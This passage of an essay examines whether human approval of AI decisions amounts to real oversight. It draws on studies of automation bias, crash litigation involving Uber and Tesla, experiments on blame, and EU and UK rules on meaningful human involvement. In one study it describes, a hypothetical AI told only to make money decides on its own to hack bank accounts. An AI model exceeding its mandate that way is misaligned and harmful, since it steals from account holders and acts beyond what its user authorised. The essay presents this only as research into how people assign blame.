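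As advocates of AI explanations hope, seeing an AI's reasoning helped people judge its answers to questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that participants who saw only the AI's answer recovered from its errors 27.5 per cent of the time and accepted its correct answers 62.5 per cent of the time. For those who also saw its reasoning, the rates were 47.5 and 89.2 per cent. Their overall accuracy was 72.5 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent for the answer-only group.

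The tasks may explain much of this. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the AI's argument against the text and spot a bad argument. A screener who reads that a health project "lacks a convincing path to scale" has nothing comparable to check the claim against. A plan for the clinics contains both kinds of claim. Its reasoning about bus timetables might help the official find a mistake, while a fluent paragraph on why the larger clinic matters more could simply persuade her.

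### Errors that reviewers can see

Beck and colleagues' experiment shows how much depends on the type of error. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants saw a table from the report and a suggested figure, and said whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, basing the wrong ones on errors that language models make in this task. Each person checked ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure.

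Participants caught 82 per cent of errors with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those where the figure came from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors in which the figure broke a rule for what counted as valid, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. In one table, a correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of accounting for electricity, and only 21 per cent of participants judged it correctly.

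AI planners make both small slips and bad assumptions. An official would probably notice if a plan assigned the smaller clinic 12,000 patients instead of 1,200. She is less likely to notice that it counts a patient as "able to travel" if a bus runs once a day. A reviewer who reliably corrects small slips may feel thorough, and look it in the records, without questioning the assumptions that decide the outcome.

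The researchers also varied the work involved in disagreeing. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. Those with the extra work corrected fewer suggestions and let more errors through, which the paper rightly presents as evidence that effort weakens review. But the extra work also deterred mistaken objections. These participants rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison (68 against 66 per cent) and no different with the other characteristics held constant.

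Half of the participants first saw three wrong suggestions and half saw three right ones, but both groups treated later suggestions alike. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy either, perhaps because it was small and few could expect to win it. Among participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, those sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate than those enthusiastic about it. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so the sceptics may differ in other ways. Suspicion was also bound to help in this task, because more than half of the suggestions that counted were wrong. It would help less with a system that was nearly always right.

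### People who trust AI too little

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found the opposite problem. Participants judged whether statements were true or false and were rewarded for accuracy. For each statement, they saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that it was true, and they could look the subject up online. The estimates were calibrated, meaning that of the statements rated 90 per cent likely to be true, about 90 per cent were.

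Call the AI's estimate *x*. Someone who always goes along with the AI, calling a statement true when *x* is above a half and false when it is below, will be right with probability

max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

Following the AI's estimate *x* alone gives an accuracy of max(*x*, 1 − *x*), which is 95 per cent when *x* is 0.95 or 0.05. Let *V*(*x*) be the accuracy that people actually achieve when they see the estimate. A person who weighed all her information correctly would do at least as well as the AI alone, because she could always use its answer, so *V*(*x*) should be at least max(*x*, 1 − *x*) for every *x*. Agarwal and colleagues found that it was clearly smaller when the AI was confident, so in those cases people would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

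Participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight, but gave too much to what they themselves had found out or thought they knew. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, as critics of automation would expect, but this barely reduced the quality of their own information.

The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and left the rest to people. Showing people the AI's estimates for the rest barely improved accuracy. But when people had to make every decision, they did much better with the estimates than without. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol instead, the best mixture of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

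The heart-sound trial is consistent with these results, because the physicians in it relied on the AI too little at first and too much later. In the first block, the AI was right 90 per cent of the time and the physicians 81 per cent, so they would have done better by accepting everything it said. By the last block, they would have done better without its advice. They made both mistakes because they could not tell how accurate the AI was. The fact-checkers had far better information about this, since they saw how confident the AI was in each case and learned the truth after every statement. The physicians had one accuracy figure, which was soon out of date.

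An official reviewing a closure plan is more like the physicians, because she won't soon learn whether the plan was right. A system can be calibrated on whether statements are true because there are databases of true and false statements. There is no such record of clinics that deserved to close, so she has little reason to give much weight to the system's confidence that one should.

### Bulk refusals and permission requests

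Outside experiments, published figures mostly cover how quickly and how often people approve things. ProPublica reported a stark case in *How Cigna Saves by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). The American health insurer Cigna used software to pick out claims in which the test or treatment was not on its list for the patient's diagnosis. A doctor had to sign the refusals but could do so in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

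Cigna disputed the account and said that the software only matched codes and involved no AI. Whether or not it was AI, the review was a formality, because nobody can weigh a medical history in 1.2 seconds. But the review time doesn't show how many refusals were mistaken. Some claims may have failed on the codes alone, in which case a longer review would have changed nothing. Someone would have to reopen a sample of the files to count the errors.

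Programmers who use AI agents approve smaller actions than an official who approves plans, and many more of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally needs the user's permission before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93 per cent of these requests. This figure alone doesn't show whether users read the requests. Most are probably harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them, as would a user who had stopped reading.

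Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent work without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Many of them seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching the work, intervening when it went wrong. Data & Society would count this as a move from steering to monitoring. Monitoring may be the more attentive form of oversight, provided that the agent does nothing irreversible before the user notices. These figures don't show how many of the agent's mistakes users caught.

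### Why people stop checking

Workload is the most obvious cause. Cigna's doctors could not have read 300,000 files in the time they spent, whatever they thought of the software. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, a little extra work was enough to reduce the number of corrections participants made. The participants were not under much pressure otherwise, so the effect would presumably be larger in a busy office.

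Approving a plan out of trust in the AI is harder to criticise, because the trust is often deserved. A summary by the HBS AI Institute describes a field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI help of differing quality. He warns that when the AI seems very good, people risk "falling asleep at the wheel" and following it without thinking. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the more reliable a system is, the more expensive it becomes to motivate people to oversee it.

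Suppose a thorough check takes $50 worth of a reviewer's effort and always reveals a flaw if there is one. If one plan in ten is flawed, she needs a reward of $500 for each flaw she finds to make checking worthwhile. If one in 100 is flawed, she needs $5,000. An employer who keeps the reward at $500 while the system improves should expect her to stop checking. This will do no harm when the plan is sound, as most will be, but she will be out of the habit of checking when a flawed one arrives.

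Persuasive explanations can make this worse or, as the LSAT results show, better. They seem most dangerous when the reviewer also can't judge the matter for herself. That inability explains why so few errors of definition were caught in the emissions tables. It doesn't explain the heart-sound trial, in which people had the right answer but abandoned it because they lacked a reason to believe themselves over the machine. More training in cardiology might not have helped them.

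Blame avoidance is the cause with the least direct evidence. No patient depended on the heart sounds, and the people who checked emissions figures were anonymous workers on an online platform. None of them would have to explain to a court or newspaper why they had disagreed with an AI. They still accepted bad recommendations, so approval can become a formality without any fear of blame. Such fear may still contribute in a hospital or a ministry, but the experiments didn't test its effect.

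The proposal screeners come a little closer, as they were making real decisions for an organisation. They followed GPT-4 most readily when it advised rejection. According to Okoone's summary, a rejection can feel easier to justify under uncertainty, and a written case against a proposal supplies the justification. The screeners might have been worried about blame, given criticism more weight than praise, or found the argument convincing, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

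Fear of blame could even make people check more. A doctor who expects to answer for a missed diagnosis has a reason to check again, and caution favours agreeing with the machine only when overruling it carries an extra penalty. The Kentucky data are still the closest thing to a test of this, but they are inconclusive. Beck and colleagues varied the effort, the first impressions and the pay, Schlicker and colleagues varied the order of judgement and the quality of the AI, and Lane and colleagues varied the explanations. None of these studies varied who would later find out what the reviewer had decided.

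## When the person who approved takes the blame

Suppose the official signs the AI system's closure plan after a quick look, and a patient of the smaller clinic later dies on the long journey to hospital. The system had counted anyone with one bus a day as able to travel, and nobody had noticed. The company that built the system and whoever chose its measure of harm both contributed to this mistake, but only the official's name is on the plan.

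*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame its human operator, even if the operator had little control over what it did. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation for safety. This can happen without anyone planning it, because of how designers divide the work between people and machines and how journalists report the accident.

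### The accidents behind the idea

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup supply failed too, because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the level of cooling water from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

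Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish agrees that the operators made things worse but objects that this account neglected the managers and designers. The managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the designers had not given the operators the information they needed.

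Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost the computer's usual protection against a stall, in which the wings stop producing enough lift. One pilot pulled the nose up, which makes a stall worse. When the nose rose far enough, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. French investigators described a combination of causes, including the equipment and the crew's training, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

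For decades, American aviation rules have made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even as autopilots have taken over most of the flying. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. By that standard, if a plane crashes during the handover, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. Elish objects that responsibility has stayed with the pilot while control has moved to the autopilot. She does not object to automation itself, which has made flying much safer.

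Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician entered certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered radiation while displaying an error that implied it had not. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a well-publicised accident, and she notes that the public learned of these accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. The technicians also could tell that something was wrong only from patients who felt pain.

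A few accidents can illustrate this pattern but can't show how common it is. Elish's evidence of blame also comes mostly from press coverage and official reports, and she sets legal liability aside. Courts have since had to decide who was at fault in two crashes involving automated cars.

### Tempe and Key Largo

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed her looking down just before the impact. Within days, Elish recounts, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and declined to rule out charges against the driver.

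Two months later, federal investigators published a preliminary report describing problems that Vasquez had not caused. The software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the modified Volvo's built-in automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. One analysis cited by Elish suggests that the Volvo would otherwise have stopped in time.

In 2019, prosecutors concluded that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The federal investigators concluded in their final report that the crash probably happened because she was distracted by her phone, and they listed Uber's inadequate oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors.

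This case supports Elish's argument fairly well. Uber built the system, turned off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and hired an operator to watch for mistakes, but prosecutors charged only the operator. She had some control, though, because she could have watched the road. How much this counts against her depends on what one can reasonably expect of a person in that job. Elish cites research showing that pilots pay less attention as automation increases, and that people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency.

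The other crash happened in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Autopilot, despite its name, is a driver assistance system that requires constant oversight. McGee testified that he had believed the car would brake for an obstacle, according to Newsio (2025).

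In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It awarded compensatory damages of $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla owed 33 per cent of this, about $43 million. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla was therefore liable for nearly three-quarters of the total award. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

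This verdict complicates the thesis. The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver, McGee, as Elish might have expected, but that share seems justified because he had admitted looking down, reaching for his phone, speeding and disregarding traffic signals. The jury also punished the manufacturer, whose technology a moral crumple zone is supposed to protect.

The arguments for Tesla fit Elish's account better than the verdict does. The company said that McGee was solely to blame and that his car was not defective, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues in a brief supporting Tesla's appeal that courts should not award punitive damages against a manufacturer when someone else is primarily responsible for the injury. Under that rule, a driver's carelessness would protect the company from punishment for how it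 designed or marketed the system.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief against the verdict, lists the appeal as pending. If the court removes only the punitive damages, Tesla will owe a share of the remaining damages equal to its share of the fault.

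Timing may partly explain why the two cases ended differently. The Tempe police chief spoke within days, whereas the Miami jury reached its verdict six years after the crash and had seen internal evidence from Tesla. Some of the crash data became available only because an independent researcher recovered it. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that the data did not exist, and Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned the company for this. But Arizona prosecutors also had plenty of time, and they knew about the software's failures when they brought their case against Vasquez.

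The type of case probably mattered more. A criminal court decides whether the accused committed an offence, and Vasquez was the only one accused. The Miami jurors could divide fault by percentage, and because the claims were based on strict liability, they could hold Tesla liable for a defective product without finding it careless. No jury divided fault between Uber and Vasquez, because Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter soon after the crash. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla refused an offer to settle for $60 million. If it had accepted, a jury might not have divided the fault in that case either.

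### When a person and an AI make a mistake together

Court cases differ in too many ways to show whether automation itself increases the blame on the human, but experimenters can describe the same mistake twice and change only whether the person was working with an AI or a human colleague. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues did this in four studies with about 1,800 English-speaking participants, reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026).

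In each study, participants read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank and made a mistake, such as lending people more than they could repay. The description did not indicate which member had caused the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the human in question was fully responsible.

In the first study, 302 people imagined being on the team. They gave themselves 47.8 points on average if their teammate was an AI and 40.8 if it was a human. A similar study with 296 people found a larger difference, 58.9 points with an AI and 48.5 with a human. Another 602 people judged an employee from the outside and gave him about 65 points when he worked with an AI. When he worked with another person, they gave him 51 points if the team had falsified clients' finances and 54 if it had only misnumbered some files.

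People therefore hold a human more responsible when the teammate is a machine, even when they are judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to *perceived autonomy*: people think that an AI works within limits set by others, while a person could have questioned the decision. In the study of outside judges, having an AI teammate raised the human's responsibility by 12.2 points, and differences in perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of those points. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. All the mistakes were hypothetical, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance.

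People shift blame towards the AI when they know that it made the harmful choice. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described a theft from bank accounts and varied who gave the instructions and who carried them out. Participants rated the human and the AI separately, each from 0 to 100, so they could fully blame both. The table gives the average blame from two studies with about 160 participants each.

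| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A human told an AI to hack the accounts, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| A human told an AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| An AI told a human to hack the accounts, and he did | 87 | 57 |
| An AI told a human to make money, and he chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

When both the human and the AI knew that the plan was to hack accounts, participants blamed the human more, whether he had given the order or followed it. When only one of them had chosen to hack, participants blamed that one more. But the user who had innocently asked for money still received a blame score of 50. In a further version, the AI chose the goal as well as the method, and the user received 49. Those scores are high for someone who had asked for nothing harmful, and they fit Elish's argument better than the other results do.

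Carro and Lagnado also found that people blamed the user less when there was another party to consider. In one study they added a developer who had skipped safety tests, and blame for the user fell while blame for the AI barely changed. In another, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had asked only for money was 28, compared with 50 in the earlier study. These comparisons use groups recruited for different studies, so they are less reliable than comparisons within one experiment, but they suggest that the jury might have blamed McGee more if it had heard less about Tesla.

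### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

An AI system can't pay damages, and American law does not treat it as a person who can be at fault. In a preregistered experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested where its share of the blame goes when a jury has to give it to someone else. The 199 American participants acted as mock jurors in two of four cases of accidental harm. In one case, an AI deleted valuable business data, and in another, a system leaked a book manuscript.

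The mock jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that made it available). Of the 190 whose answers passed an attention check in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without the AI.

Three participants initially divided the fault for the leaked manuscript the same way, giving 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One then moved all of the AI's share to the deployer, raising the deployer's share to 55 per cent. Another divided the AI's share among the other three in proportion to their existing shares, which gave the victim 12 per cent, the deployer 47 and the user 41. The third gave the victim 25 per cent, the deployer 30 and the user 45,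 so the deployer's share fell.

Nguyen and colleagues call it *blame leakage* when the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. If the deployer ought to take on all of the AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee, blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgements (73 per cent). But that standard counts the second participant's answer as leakage, although she kept the other parties' relative shares of blame the same. If only more than proportional increases count, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 judgements (27 per cent). The user, the closest equivalent to an approver, gained blame in 16 of those.

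Most participants therefore did not shift blame to the user when they could no longer blame the AI. Even the smaller figure may be too high. Some people might have changed their answers when dividing the fault a second time even if they had not learned that the AI was exempt, and the experiment had no control group to check this.

The experiment also bears on the suspicion that the Miami jurors found Tesla partly at fault because it could afford to pay. In the last phase, participants saw how their percentages would translate into damages. For some, the damages depended on a threshold, so that a victim might get nothing if he was 50 per cent at fault. Only 10 of 258 judgements under such rules crossed the threshold after participants learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not learned of a threshold. Mock jurors seldom adjusted the fault to change who paid. But nobody told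 them how rich each party was, so the result is weak evidence about a case against a famous company.

Earlier research on cars has produced conflicting results. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Awad and colleagues in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human one when both made mistakes. They also cite work by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

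### Why delegators escape blame and approvers attract it

Operators and users often take much of the blame for what machines did. An official who approves an AI's plan may therefore get less protection than dictators got by delegating in the Zurich game, even though she also didn't make the choice herself. Receivers in that game punished dictators far less for delegating an unfair choice than for making it themselves.

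The most likely explanation is that a delegator gives up the last decision and an approver keeps it. The delegate in Zurich could still choose the fair split after the dictator had delegated the choice. The official can still refuse the plan after the AI system has finished it, which puts her in the delegate's position. In Anselm and colleagues' voting experiment, recipients likewise gave the heaviest punishment to whoever cast the deciding vote. The Therac-25 case also fits, because the press did not blame the technicians, who could not see the overdoses and so had no chance to refuse them.

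Carro and Lagnado's results show that acting last is not enough to draw the most blame. When an AI hacked accounts on a user's orders, participants blamed the user far more. They also blamed the human more when a human hacked accounts on an AI's orders, apparently because they thought the human could have refused. A better explanation is that blame goes to the last party who knew what would happen and seemed free to stop it. People assume that a human had that freedom, but may need evidence before they assume it of an AI.

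If so, approving a plan could bring the official more blame than delegating the decision completely. If she tells a system to save money and lets it choose which clinic to close, she is in much the same position as the user who asked only for money. If she reads the plan and signs it, she has endorsed the method as well as the goal, like the user who ordered the hacking. The comparison is imperfect because that user thought of the crime himself, and Carro and Lagnado did not test a person who could only approve or veto. An experimenter could test the explanation directly by describing one harmful plan and varying only whether a person had the power to stop it.

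Another possible explanation is that approvers take the blame because a machine is hard to blame. If so, approving an AI's plan should draw more blame than approving a deputy's. But Leib and colleagues found that observers punished a selfish decision equally whether the advice behind it came from an AI or a person. In their study, the decision-maker clearly had the final say and was the only one observers could punish. In the bank scenarios, nobody knew who had the final say, and people did hold the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI. Both results make sense if people care mainly about who could have stopped the harm and, when they don't know, assume it was the human.

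None of this shows that the blame is fair. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority from real authority, and an approver always has formal authority but may have little real authority. In the earlier example, the official knew the file well enough to choose for herself only a fifth of the time, but observers can't tell from her signature when she did. Those who blame her because she could have refused are right about her formal authority, but they may greatly overestimate what she knew.

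### Why the prospect of blame may not make people check

If approvers attract blame and know it, they should be reluctant to approve plans they doubt. In the earlier threshold illustration, a recommendation reduced the official's blame for approving a bad plan by *s* and increased her blame for overruling a good one by *d*. If approval attracts extra blame instead of reducing it, *s* is negative. Setting it to −0.5 and leaving *d* at 0.5 lowers the threshold for rejecting a plan from 75 per cent to

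(1 + 0.5) / (2 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 50 per cent,

which is where it would be if nobody had recommended anything.

Real operators have faced both penalties. Commentators blamed the staff at Three Mile Island for overriding an automatic safety system, and prosecutors charged Vasquez after she failed to override one.

A negative *s* should also make the official check more carefully. Suppose she thinks a plan has a 10 per cent chance of being bad. If she signs it unread, her expected blame is 0.05 units when *s* is 0.5 and 0.15 units when *s* is −0.5. A check that always revealed a bad plan would spare her that blame, so it would be three times as valuable to her in the second case. Yet people in the experiments on AI-assisted review let many errors through.

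Much of this contradiction disappears when we separate two comparisons. Elish compares an operator's blame with her control, while *s* is based on comparing an approver's blame with what she would have faced for making the same mistake without a recommendation. In studies that measured something like this, *s* was slightly positive, at about 0.2 for people who took selfish advice and 0.1 for radiologists who agreed with a mistaken AI. An official might therefore take 90 per cent of the blame she would have faced alone for a plan over which she had a fifth of the control. She would be in a moral crumple zone, but she would have slightly less reason to check the plan than if she had made it herself. The study of bank teams doesn't contradict this, because it compared an AI teammate with a human one rather than with working alone.

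Even so, 90 per cent of the blame for a patient's death should be enough to make most people read a plan carefully. If they don't, it may be because they underestimate the blame they would receive. In the last study by Nyilasy and colleagues, with 601 participants, people who imagined working with an AI gave themselves 55.6 points of responsibility, while observers gave a person in the same position 64.1. But the gap was just as large when the teammate was human (45.3 against 55.1), so working with an AI did not make people less aware of their own responsibility. The study also measured how responsible people were thought to be, not how much blame they expected from others. More direct evidence comes from Oexl and Grossman's game, in which delegates underestimated their share of the punishment.

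People can also predict the blame correctly but misjudge the danger. McGee presumably knew that a driver who hits someone while looking for his phone will be in trouble, but by his own account he expected the car to brake. If the official thinks a plan has only a 1 per cent chance of being bad, she risks 0.015 units of expected blame by signing it unread, even when *s* is −0.5. That is less than she would risk with a 10 per cent chance when *s* is 0.5. As AI systems become more reliable, heavier blame may therefore do little more than offset the growing belief that nothing will go wrong.

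The evidence is strongest for the claim that approvers often lack the means to check. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught only 31 per cent of the errors that broke a rule about which figures were valid. If the official's review is no better than that, it saves her about 0.047 units of blame on a plan with a 10 per cent chance of being bad, even with *s* at −0.5. A perfect review with *s* at 0.5 would save her slightly more, so tripling the blame would not make up for the weaker check. The operators at Three Mile Island had every reason to be careful, but more fear would not have helped them see a valve position that the control room did not display.

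Finally, approvers may fear the blame for overruling a good plan even more than the blame for approving a bad one. If *d* rises to 2 while *s* stays at −0.5, the threshold goes back up to about 67 per cent, and the official again approves plans she thinks are probably bad. The studies of mock jurors give this some support, but nobody has yet shown that approvers hold back for this reason. Fear of overruling could explain why someone leaves a plan unread only if she expects to sign it whatever she finds, because reading it doesn't commit her to anything.

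These explanations would call for different remedies. An official who underestimates the blame might respond to a clear warning, and one who is afraid to overrule the system might need protection when she does. An official who lacks the means to check the plan might spend another week on it after a warning, but she would still not see the 199 other plans that the critics discarded.

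## Rules and designs meant to keep approval real

Courts and regulators have had to work out what a person must do before a decision counts as theirs. If clicking "approve" were enough, a company could pay someone to approve everything its software decided, and so easily evade any law restricting automated decisions.

### How the law recognises a token decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Regulators still treat a decision as solely automated if an employee routinely applies a machine's output and has no actual influence on the result. For the review to count, the reviewer needs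 the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which would not tell her how it had weighted the factors in her score. SCHUFA said that its customers made the actual decisions. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had made no decision, and the lender generally could not explain it.

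The ruling depended on how banks used the score. A German court had found that banks refused almost all applicants with low scores, and a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, identifies this finding as the reason the score counted as a decision. If bank staff often departed from the score, it might count only as advice. Agreement with the score is an imperfect sign that staff review is a formality, because a careful loan officer would also refuse nearly all low scorers if nearly all of them defaulted. But the ruling was largely about who had to explain the score, and a score that settles most cases needs explaining however carefully staff review it.

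Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has loosened its rules on automated decision-making (ADM). According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, rules in force since February 2026 replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, explains this phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer must look at the case before the decision takes effect, have the discretion to change the decision and understand the system's limitations. Occasional spot checks are not enough because they leave the other cases unreviewed.

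The ICO found that many employers failed this test without realising it. They told the regulator that their recruitment software only supported managers' decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO's report on the findings, describes a manager who sees a red, amber or green score for each candidate. He reads the green candidates' answers before making a real decision, but only glances at the red candidates' answers before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though he clicked the button and his training had told him to review everyone.

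Regulators have an easier task when no human reviewed a decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that no human had reviewed the suspensions and that Uber has appealed. Because no human was involved, the case does not show how much review would have satisfied the rule.

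All these rules protect people only from decisions about them as individuals. A plan to close a clinic affects 1,200 patients but doesn't involve evaluating any of them, so it probably falls outside Article 22 and its British replacement, even if the official signs it quickly.

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of AI systems as well as their use. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to build them so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody has said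 exactly how companies should provide this oversight or who should do it.

### Whether oversight rules protect the wrong party

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. People seem unable to provide the oversight the policies expect of them, and as a result the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency criticised for using an unreliable risk score can reply that a trained official makes the final decision. If the official then misses a mistake, she could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it.

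Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that the decision is suitable for one and that their proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, share the worry about scapegoats but want the law to specify oversight more exactly. The usual term, "human in the loop", covers jobs that have little in common. To separate them, Chiodo and colleagues borrow from the theory of computation, in which a program can pause to ask an outside source a question. They call this a *real query* if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and they don't count the power to halt the program.

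Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a navigation system. A driver who can only accept or reject one route answers no real query, and they call her role *trivial monitoring*. The official who receives a single closure plan is in the same position. A driver who picks from several finished routes answers one query, and if she also settles the stops, the timing and the kind of road as the system works, she answers many. Chiodo and colleagues still consider the power to stop a machine important for safety, but they argue that the law should distinguish it from real involvement and assign responsibility accordingly. They also accept that the more often a person and a machine pass the work back and forth, the harder it is to say who was responsible for the result, even though the result becomes easier to explain.

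Precision will help only if people can do the job the law specifies. Beck and colleagues' participants had the rules for valid figures on every screen and still missed most breaches, so more exact instructions might not have helped them. Green therefore seems right to ask for evidence. But an agency can't test its oversight until it has said what the overseer will do, so his proposal needs something like the precision Chiodo and colleagues want. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test whether people decide better in the more involved roles.

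### Judging first and writing reasons

In one simple design, the reviewer records her own judgement before she sees the machine's. This should stop the recommendation from becoming her starting point, but it brought no measurable benefit in the heart-sound trial.

The recorded answers may still be useful to the hospital. Suppose its doctors alone classify 75 per cent of recordings correctly, the AI classifies 90 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. With only two possible answers, they will agree on 70 per cent of recordings, with both right on 67.5 per cent and both wrong on 2.5 per cent. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, so does agreement. The hospital could therefore notice a change without knowing any of the correct answers, but it would still have to find out whether the doctors or the AI had got worse. Schlicker and colleagues did not test this use of the answers.

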